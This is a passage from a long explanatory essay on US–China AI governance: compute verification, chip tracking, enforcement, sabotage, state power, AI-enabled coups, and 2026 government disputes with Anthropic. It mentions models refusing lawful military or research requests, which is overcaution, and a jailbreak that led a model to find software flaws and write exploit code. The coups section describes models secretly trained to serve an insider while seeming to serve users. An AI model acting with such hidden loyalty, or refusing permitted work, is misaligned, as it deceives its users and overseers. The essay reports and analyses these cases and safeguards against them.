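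Attached devices need safeguards too, because a network tap could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, scan the devices before installing them, and take a random sample apart. Human inspectors could live at the site for a time with limited contact with home, since some of what they learned might be out of date within months. AI systems could also inspect the site, and their operators could then erase what the systems had learned, but nobody knows when such systems will be reliable enough.

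No one has yet built a trusted cluster suitable for the United States and China. Dozens of companies contribute to an AI chip and the computer around it, and any of them could hide a weakness in the hardware on behalf of a government. Scher and Thiergart think solving this might take years of collaboration. Publishing the details of a verification method would help both countries trust it, but could help a cheater defeat it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest making some checks public and keeping others secret.

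Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Over time, a fixed limit on training compute covers too many harmless models and misses too many dangerous ones. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit that only the largest training run reaches today would cover runs one sixteenth the size of the largest within two years. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, and researchers have already recommended raising that threshold to 10²⁶.

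Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year, and chips double in speed every two years. After three years, a model that now takes 30,000 chips three months to train would need only about 1,300 chips for the same three months. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips, so they might not reliably detect one this small.

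A model can also become more dangerous after training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training. Giving a model more computing power when it answers questions can improve its performance too, and a limit on training doesn't cover that.

Developers may not need to keep all their chips in one place either. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using chips spread across several continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether developers can train the most advanced models this way. If they can, inspectors will have to watch many more small sites.

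Chip tracking also depends on only a few companies being able to make the chips. In 2023 those companies were TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years or even decades from self-sufficiency, and another that some Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Very strict export controls could help China become self-sufficient sooner by giving it more reason to innovate.

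Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power than before. But each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. The United States and China would also have to agree on each reduction or trust an expert panel to decide.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability forever. They see its role as overseeing the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. An agreement between the leading countries could still be worthwhile, because in the next few years they mainly need to know about each other's largest projects, which are the easiest to detect.

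### What would a violator lose?

Inspectors will sometimes find suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection or a temporary halt at the data centre. Partial penalties could follow. It may also be unclear whether a company or its government is to blame. If the agreement required governments to report violations by their own companies, a government that stayed silent would look complicit.

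Once a violation is clear, the other countries could stop selling chips to the violator. This would work slowly, because the violator would keep the chips it already has. It is also a weak threat against China, which has faced American restrictions on advanced AI chips since October 2022. Offering to loosen chip controls may be more useful than threatening to tighten them. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how a buyer uses its chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. China could then get more chips by accepting inspections and would risk losing that access if it cheated, but the United States would risk China later breaking the agreement and keeping the chips.

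Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can act faster by closing a customer's account, as they already do when customers break their terms. But the customer may be able to move to another provider, and closing accounts wouldn't affect a country that owns its data centres.

A more drastic idea is to make chips that stop working, or slow to about 1 per cent of their normal speed, unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down much of another country's AI, including diagnostic tools in its hospitals. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce this danger, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

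Economic sanctions and the loss of shared benefits, such as access to other countries' models, would have more effect on countries that depend on foreign AI than on the United States and China, which can build their own. Those two could still hurt each other with trade sanctions, but at a high cost to themselves. Hoffman's review has little evidence on enforcement outside trade, so it provides little basis for judging whether penalties would restrain a great power.

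### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage. A country might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's project, and physically attack its data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this already exists.

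The strongest argument for using sabotage as enforcement is that it needs neither a treaty nor trust. Ordinary penalties also come too late if the cheat has already gained a decisive lead, while sabotage could stop the project before then.

However, sabotage requires much of the same information as verification. A government would have to know that a dangerous project existed, where it was and how far it had got. It would also have to decide how much progress to tolerate. If it waited too long, the threat would fail, and if it acted too early, it could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model.

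The damage might also be temporary, because the developer could keep copies of its model elsewhere and rebuild, perhaps in a better-protected place. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, so a threat to do so may not be believable. The threat of a covert cyberattack is more believable, but the attack might achieve only a short delay. Supporters can reply that even a moderate risk of losing an expensive project could make a government more careful.

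The threat could also make inspections harder to arrange. A country that expected sabotage would want to hide its data centres and be reluctant to give its rival a list of them. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement. Fear of it might help persuade governments to negotiate, but an agreement with inspections would probably need some assurance that inspectors were not identifying targets.

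### What has to start before the negotiations

Scher and Thiergart list preparations that would take too long if governments started them only once they wanted a treaty. Some require rivals to cooperate, but a government or company could start others alone.

| Preparation | Estimated time | Who could start |
|---|---|---|
| Recording existing chips and new production | Under 1 year for a basic registry, longer to find older chips | Any government, for chips on its territory |
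| Secure processors for existing chips | 1–3 years | Chip companies, though both sides would have to examine the design |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, or up to 8 on the estimate Ansari cites | Chip companies, with the same condition |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Probably years | Only the two sides together |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Chip companies |
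| Protecting models against theft by states | Possibly many years | Developers and their governments |

The last of these is important for verification because inspectors can monitor how people use a model only if they know where all its copies are. Chips that could run models but not train them would let a country keep using AI during a halt to training, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to secure such chips against a capable government.

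Keeping records of chips is the most urgent step, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold without one. It is also relatively cheap and would help governments enforce their own laws even if no treaty followed. Research on secure hardware has received little money relative to its importance. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and paying expert attackers to try to break them before manufacturing the hardware in large numbers.

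In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker recommends that governments develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers and precedents to expand it quickly if they later want a stronger agreement. The United States and China could begin with a joint trial on an old model that neither minds revealing.

If work on secure chips began in early 2027, they could be in wide use between 2029 and 2032 by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, or between mid-2032 and 2035 by the estimate Ansari cites. A government that starts only after a crisis would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, interviews and spies for years.

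## When does government involvement increase the benefits of AI, and when the harms?

Governments would have to run most of an AI agreement. They would track chips, admit inspectors and punish violations, and they could use the same powers to race each other to develop AI, spy on citizens or silence critics. Government involvement therefore tends to make both the best and the worst outcomes of AI more extreme. It is most likely to help when people outside the executive can see what the executive is doing and reverse its mistakes.

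### Why states are amplifiers

A company can change its products, refuse customers and lobby politicians, but a state has powers that companies lack, and each can help or harm. It can pass laws that bind everyone on its territory, pay for projects with taxes, imprison people who reveal its secrets, and use force.

| Power | A helpful use | A harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Compel | Make every developer test its models | Make a developer remove its safeguards |
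| Fund | Pay for safety research | Pay for an arms race |
| Classify | Keep thieves away from a dangerous model | Hide accidents from the public |
| Buy | Insist that suppliers meet safety standards | Punish a supplier for criticising the government |
| Use force | Shut down a criminal project | Suppress political opponents |

Suppose, for illustration, that private action raises people's welfare by 1 if its aims are good and lowers it by 1 if they are bad, while state action raises or lowers it by 10. If the chance of good aims is 60 per cent in both cases, private action brings an average gain of 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1) and state action brings an average gain of 2. However, the worst case under state action is a loss of 10, compared with a loss of 1 under private action.

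Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to involve the state, because one cares about the average outcome and the other about avoiding disaster. Both should care a great deal about the 60 per cent chance of good aims. Raising it to 70 per cent adds 0.2 to the average for private action and 2 for state action, so a safeguard that improves this chance is worth ten times as much when it applies to a government. If the chance falls to 45 per cent, state action does more harm than good on average.

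The illustration leaves out incompetence, though a government with excellent aims can still write a bad rule. It also assumes that nothing terrible happens if the government isn't involved. If a reckless company could cause a loss of 10 by itself, keeping the government out would no longer avoid the worst case. That risk is the best argument for involvement, and the argument gets stronger as companies build more capable systems.

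### What governments can add

Governments can contribute most obviously by setting safety rules. A developer that takes precautions alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which gives it an excuse to relax them. A law that binds every developer removes much of that excuse.

Governments can also help protect models from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identified 38 ways to steal a trained model and set out five levels of security. It concluded that developers could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a thief has no reason to keep a model's safeguards.

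Companies and governments each have information the other needs. A developer sees how criminals try to misuse its model, while an intelligence agency may know who they are. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearing house for software security flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part and to warn officials quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

Another benefit of government involvement is legitimacy. A few executives now decide how much AI risk to impose on people who never agreed to it and can't vote them out. An elected parliament has more right to make that decision by passing a law, but this argument only weakly supports involvement by governments that don't face elections or independent courts.

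Governments can also widen access by paying for uses of AI that the market neglects. In 2024 the United States began piloting a National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers computing time. Many governments at the Geneva dialogue wanted similar help across borders.

### How they can make things worse

Government involvement can make an AI race more hostile, because a government may fear losing a war while a company risks losing money. In Armstrong's race model, teams take fewer precautions when there is more enmity between them. Governments can also use public money to keep a race going after investors would have stopped funding it.

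Secrecy can protect a dangerous technology and still encourage others to build it. British scientists helped make the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain began its own weapons programme and tested a bomb in 1952. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from spotting errors, which is a serious problem in AI because developers often don't know what their models can do.

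Surveillance used to take a lot of labour because someone had to read the files. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population at once. A rule against unlawful surveillance wouldn't prevent this, because buying the records is legal.

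Established AI companies may shape regulation to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. AI companies have an opportunity to do this now because governments depend on their expertise. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for judging the severity of "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Such a scale would be useful, and these companies know the subject better than most officials. But if it became law, smaller rivals would have to pass a test that these companies had partly written.

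Bad rules can also do damage long after governments abandon them. In the 1990s the United States, hoping to read foreign messages, allowed companies to export only weak encryption. It relaxed the rules in 2000, but fifteen years later researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption, because nobody had removed it. This also put Americans at risk, though the rules were supposed to protect them.

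### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the UN in December 1953. He wanted to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its use in weapons. Many governments now want something similar for AI. The United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and fuel, and trained foreign scientists. The Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and France ran their own programmes.

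This help brought benefits. Research reactors make radioactive materials that hospitals use to diagnose disease and treat cancer, and about 30 countries now have nuclear power stations. The programme also led to the IAEA and its inspectors.

Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use helped India build a bomb. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor to test a nuclear device, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Many of the research reactors that the United States supplied to other countries ran on uranium suitable for bombs, and in 1978 it began a long effort to convert them to safer fuel.

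For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann, whose later study with Lupu credited the NPT with reducing proliferation, collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, allowing for other influences such as industrial capacity and military disputes. They were, especially if they also faced a military threat. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann thinks civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident of success, so they are more willing to try when a threat appears.

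Critics replied that causation may run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a civilian reactor. Fuhrmann had considered this and argued that it couldn't explain the whole pattern. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks the danger comes mainly from help with sensitive technology, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The results also rest on few cases, as do those for the NPT.

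Nicholas Miller raised a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Power programmes give a country skills useful for building weapons, but they also attract attention, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

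These findings can be reconciled because Fuhrmann measured cooperation agreements, many of which never led to a power station, while Miller studied countries with power programmes. The research suggests that nuclear help is safest when the recipient continues to depend on the supplier, and most dangerous when it gives the recipient the means to make bomb material.

The risk of misuse favours giving countries access to AI models over the internet instead of handing over the models themselves. The supplier could then watch how the models are used and withdraw access from countries that misuse them. But recipients would have to trust the supplier not to withdraw access for other reasons.

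### Should a government build the most advanced AI itself?

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A government could run such a project itself, take over the leading companies, or combine their work under its supervision.

A single national project would end the race between domestic companies, so if it were well ahead of foreign rivals, it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Guards would have fewer sites to protect. Diplomacy might also be easier, because a rival government could negotiate with one body able to keep its promises, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Supporters add that no private company should control a technology that could decide a war.

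However, announcing the project could start the international race it was meant to win. China might reasonably conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive lead, and respond with a larger project of its own or with sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors objected to an AI Manhattan Project partly for this reason. With only one project, there would also be no competitor to show that another approach to safety worked better. Having fewer sites would not guarantee security either, since Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project.

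The Manhattan Project is also a warning that government projects can escape oversight and continue after their original purpose is gone. Harry Truman had been vice-president for nearly three months but learned the project's details only after he became president in April 1945. The United States had started the project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who then left on moral grounds.

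*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar et al., 2024) leans against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. That seems right as long as several developers are close in capability and a government can regulate all of them. The case for a single project would be stronger if one company were about to gain a decisive lead anyway, because the choice would then be between a public and a private monopoly.

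### Coups with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme danger of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and experts to plan, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

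AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

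- **Loyalty to a leader.** A president could insist that military and government AI systems follow his instructions, with no exception for illegal ones.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. Later models might inherit this loyalty if the first one helped to build them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could get sole use of systems that were much better than everyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

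A centralised state project would increase the risk from exclusive access to advanced AI, because no one else in the country would have comparable AI to that of the project's leaders. But company executives could also plot to seize power, so keeping AI private would not solve the problem.

The report proposes safeguards against AI-assisted coups. Developers and governments should agree on rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and write them into the instructions for training models and into government contracts. Independent auditors should check AI systems for hidden loyalties. Several groups, including courts and legislatures, should have access to advanced systems, so that no faction has them to itself. The armed forces should avoid depending on any one supplier or letting any one official command most of their AI.

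The argument is speculative, since it assumes AI much better than today's at replacing soldiers and officials. A coup also needs either public acceptance or enough force to succeed without it. Safeguards that let a system refuse illegal orders might also lead it to wrongly refuse a lawful one, perhaps during a battle, and this problem has already reached the courts.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

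Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, which in early 2026 demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons, but did not rule them out permanently. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use.

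The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing largely about who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a serious point, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that the government can stop buying a product it distrusts.

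The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three steps that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took against Anthropic between 27 February and 3 March. They designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pointed out that officials were also threatening to use an emergency production law to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

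Two courts reached opposite results on the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which it probably would not have done if it feared sabotage.

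On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the decision was reasonable, not whether Claude was dangerous, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to malicious suppliers.

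Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

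The dispute also complicates the safeguards against coups. A contract for "any lawful use" formally forbids a coup, but someone has to decide at the time what is lawful. If suppliers learn that a model's refusals can get them blacklisted, they will have a reason to build models that refuse less. A company's refusal to accept such a contract is a weak safeguard anyway, since another supplier can accept it. It would be better for Congress to decide which military uses to forbid, and to bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

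### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards so that they could use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

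Officials were worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could do the same. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

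The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter, which the company says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also led the company to promise officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The power to stop a model within hours could be extremely valuable if the model were dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how the US government acted. The government's letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since pressed for a settled review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

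The power to turn off a company's AI products also gives officials influence over matters unrelated to safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors might worry about a government that could turn off its products at will. A company in that position may give in to the government on other issues.

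The order gave other countries a reason to doubt American promises of access. Under NPT+, governments might be offered online access to foreign models in return for giving up advanced AI, but they now know that a single letter from Washington can end that access in an evening. A treaty would need to specify when suppliers may cut members off and who decides.

### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court upheld the blacklisting, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

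The accord is a much gentler use of state power than the two orders, so it can do less harm, and probably less good. A president's attention may push companies to act sooner, and an auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. But a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. The accord also depends on the president's relations with six companies, one of which his government was still fighting in court. A signatory might hesitate to criticise him, or expect leniency if it kept quiet.

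### What separates good involvement from bad

**Oversight** has to come soon enough to limit harm. Lin's ruling came almost six months after the designation, and Anthropic says the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business by September. The Fable order ended before any court ruled on it. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse within, say, ten days unless a judge or an independent panel had seen the evidence. Anthropic says Commerce Department researchers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. Requiring officials to consult those researchers first might have led to a narrower order.

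**Divided authority** guards against bad decisions only if every part has to agree. If two independent bodies would each approve 30 per cent of bad decisions, 9 per cent get through when both must approve, but 51 per cent do when either one is enough. The Pentagon had the second arrangement, because it could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the government needed to win under only one of them. Requiring more approvals also delays good decisions and sometimes blocks them.

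**Transparency** lets people outside government judge whether its decisions are sensible. Governments can't publish instructions for a jailbreak, but they can publish the standard they applied and show the details to cleared experts outside the agency. Officials would find it harder to use a safety order to punish a company if they had to state publicly how much more a jailbroken model could do than models already on sale. Contracts for military AI could also state which uses they forbid, so that legislators could learn the limits without a lawsuit.

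Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, help only if the review is good. Suppose a rule has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 1 a year for ten years, and otherwise brings a loss of 1 a year. If it runs for the full ten years, its average value is 2. If legislators review it after two years and always make the right choice, its value rises to 5.2. If their choice is no better than a coin toss, it falls to 1.2. In this example, the review raises the rule's value only if legislators are right more than 60 per cent of the time. Renewal can also become a habit. Congress extended a law on foreign surveillance in 2012, 2018 and 2024, although the last extension was shorter and added some restrictions.

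**Reciprocal limits abroad** make it easier for a government to accept limits at home. The most persuasive military argument against restrictions such as Anthropic's is that they bind a country's own forces but not the enemy's. If the United States and China wrote down the understanding Bessent described on human involvement in military decisions, and found a way to verify it, the Pentagon would lose less by accepting a similar rule in its contracts and in American law. Reciprocity does little against domestic surveillance or a coup, because the victims are a government's own citizens and a foreign rival may be glad to see them weakened. People have to rely on their own courts, legislatures and elections to guard against those dangers.

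## Can the outcome be predicted?

The outcome can be predicted only roughly, and not far ahead. A US–Chinese agreement to limit frontier AI looks unlikely in the next few years. Longer-range political forecasts have a poor record, and the odds could change a great deal if governments made certain choices or AI caused a serious accident.

### Why pessimists expect failure

Pessimists point out that the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, are competing with each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes the United States as "publicly committed to winning a race". In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the two countries.

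Some pessimists also oppose an agreement. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* calls the idea "a grave mistake" on the grounds that China will use any means to replace the United States as the world's superpower. Opinions like this affect the odds of a treaty, since the United States can ratify one only if two thirds of the Senate votes for it.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory supports the pessimists. He is a realist, meaning that he explains what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to consider whether a deal would help its rival more, even if both would gain. Mearsheimer was writing about security after the Cold War, but his argument would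 apply at least as strongly to AI if a lead could bring lasting military superiority.

Pessimists can accept that an agreement is possible and still argue that it is unlikely. Suppose restraint that involves real sacrifice requires three things: both governments want it, inspectors can verify it, and negotiators finish before the technology makes their text obsolete. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. That estimate is probably too low, because governments that badly wanted an agreement would also spend more on verification and negotiate faster.

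Someone can also expect little from the talks and still ask for more. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that can be achieved, but Brookings quotes him as wanting the talks to aim for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as well as constraints on China's.

### Why optimists expect success

Optimists think self-interest will push governments the other way. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that neither Washington nor Beijing would want anyone to build an AI that nobody could control. Each would therefore set binding safety standards for its own companies, and the two would then press the rest of the world to do the same. Each could take the first step without trusting the other.

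*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that each country might sabotage the other's projects to avoid being dominated, and concludes that "China and the US must cut a deal on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). This recommendation doesn't show that a deal is likely, because governments often fail to do what would be good for them.

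Governments could also support the same treaty for different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt mainly because AI far more capable than people might escape human control. It points out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and instability between countries, so a government that worried only about jobs might still sign.

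Governments act on a shared danger only if they believe in it, so many optimists expect agreement to follow an incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some idea of how long that might take. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031. If agreement depends on a disaster of this size, it may therefore come too late to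 keep up with the technology.

Smaller incidents may be enough to produce smaller agreements. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel soon after the Hugging Face break-in, although they had already planned a dialogue. But if an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for an attack and speed up its own military projects.

### The conditional view, premise by premise

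Emery-Xu and colleagues hold something close to the conditional view. They ask how much intrusive monitoring states will accept, and reply that "the answer is unknown". Singer (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in May that earlier US–Chinese dialogues on AI had failed but that "this time could be different". The view rests on three premises:

1. More than one outcome is stable, so either an agreement or a race could last once it began.
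2. What governments believe and decide determines which of these outcomes they reach.
3. Power, interests and technology don't fix those beliefs and decisions in advance.

The first premise holds in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma that the countries play only once. It is therefore more plausible for measures that require little sacrifice, such as reporting accidents, than for a long halt by countries that each expect a lead to be decisive.

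*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, also challenges this premise. It studies games in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs, and shows that this small uncertainty can leave only one of two stable outcomes. With two players, the remaining outcome is the one in which each makes the choice that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. In the earlier example of an assurance game, restraint is the better choice only if the other side has more than a two-thirds chance of showing restraint. At 50 per cent it is not, so the payoffs alone would lead both countries to race.

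Later theorists found that both outcomes remain possible if public information is precise enough compared with private information. Governments do a lot to make information public, through summits, treaties and inspections. Even if the original result applied fully, modest decisions could reverse it. Changing any two of the game's four payoffs by one point each in favour of cooperation would bring the threshold below one half, and both countries would then show restraint.

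The second premise fits Gorbachev's decision after Reykjavik to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, which made a treaty possible. But it leaves out luck, such as a leader dying or a test going wrong in a week when the two governments are already quarrelling. A more accurate premise would be that beliefs, decisions and accidents together determine the outcome.

Evidence for the third premise is hard to find because history can't be rerun. *Hit or Miss?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2009) comes close to an experiment by comparing 59 assassinations of national leaders with attempts that failed, often by chance. Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries whose autocrat survived. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. So who leads a country can change its path even in similar circumstances,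 at least where one person holds most of the power. This supports the premise only indirectly, because Jones and Olken did not study treaties.

### Objections to the conditional view

The conditional view is substantial only if it means that the chance of an effective agreement varies a lot with the decisions it names. It would then be false if the chance were 10 per cent whatever governments did. A critic could call the view trivial if it meant only that the outcome depends on something, since every outcome does.

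Mearsheimer would probably object that power and incentives determine the decisions too, so a leader who ignored them would soon have to change course or lose office. But realists disagree about which policy the incentives favor. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser started from similar assumptions and concluded that cooperation is often the safest policy for a selfish state, because an arms race can frighten a rival into becoming more dangerous. One of them may be wrong, but if scholars with decades to think about it can't agree on which policy the incentives favor, presidents probably have more than one choice.

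Another objection is that there is no "we" to make the choice. Humanity has no body that can decide to be careful, and even one government may not act as a unit. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and power to apply national law consistently, let alone enforce a treaty. However, the conditional view doesn't depend on there being a single chooser. Thousands of drivers can cause a traffic jam that none of them chose. For AI, many of the most important decisions belong to a much smaller group, including two presidents, their senior officials and the heads of perhaps ten companies.

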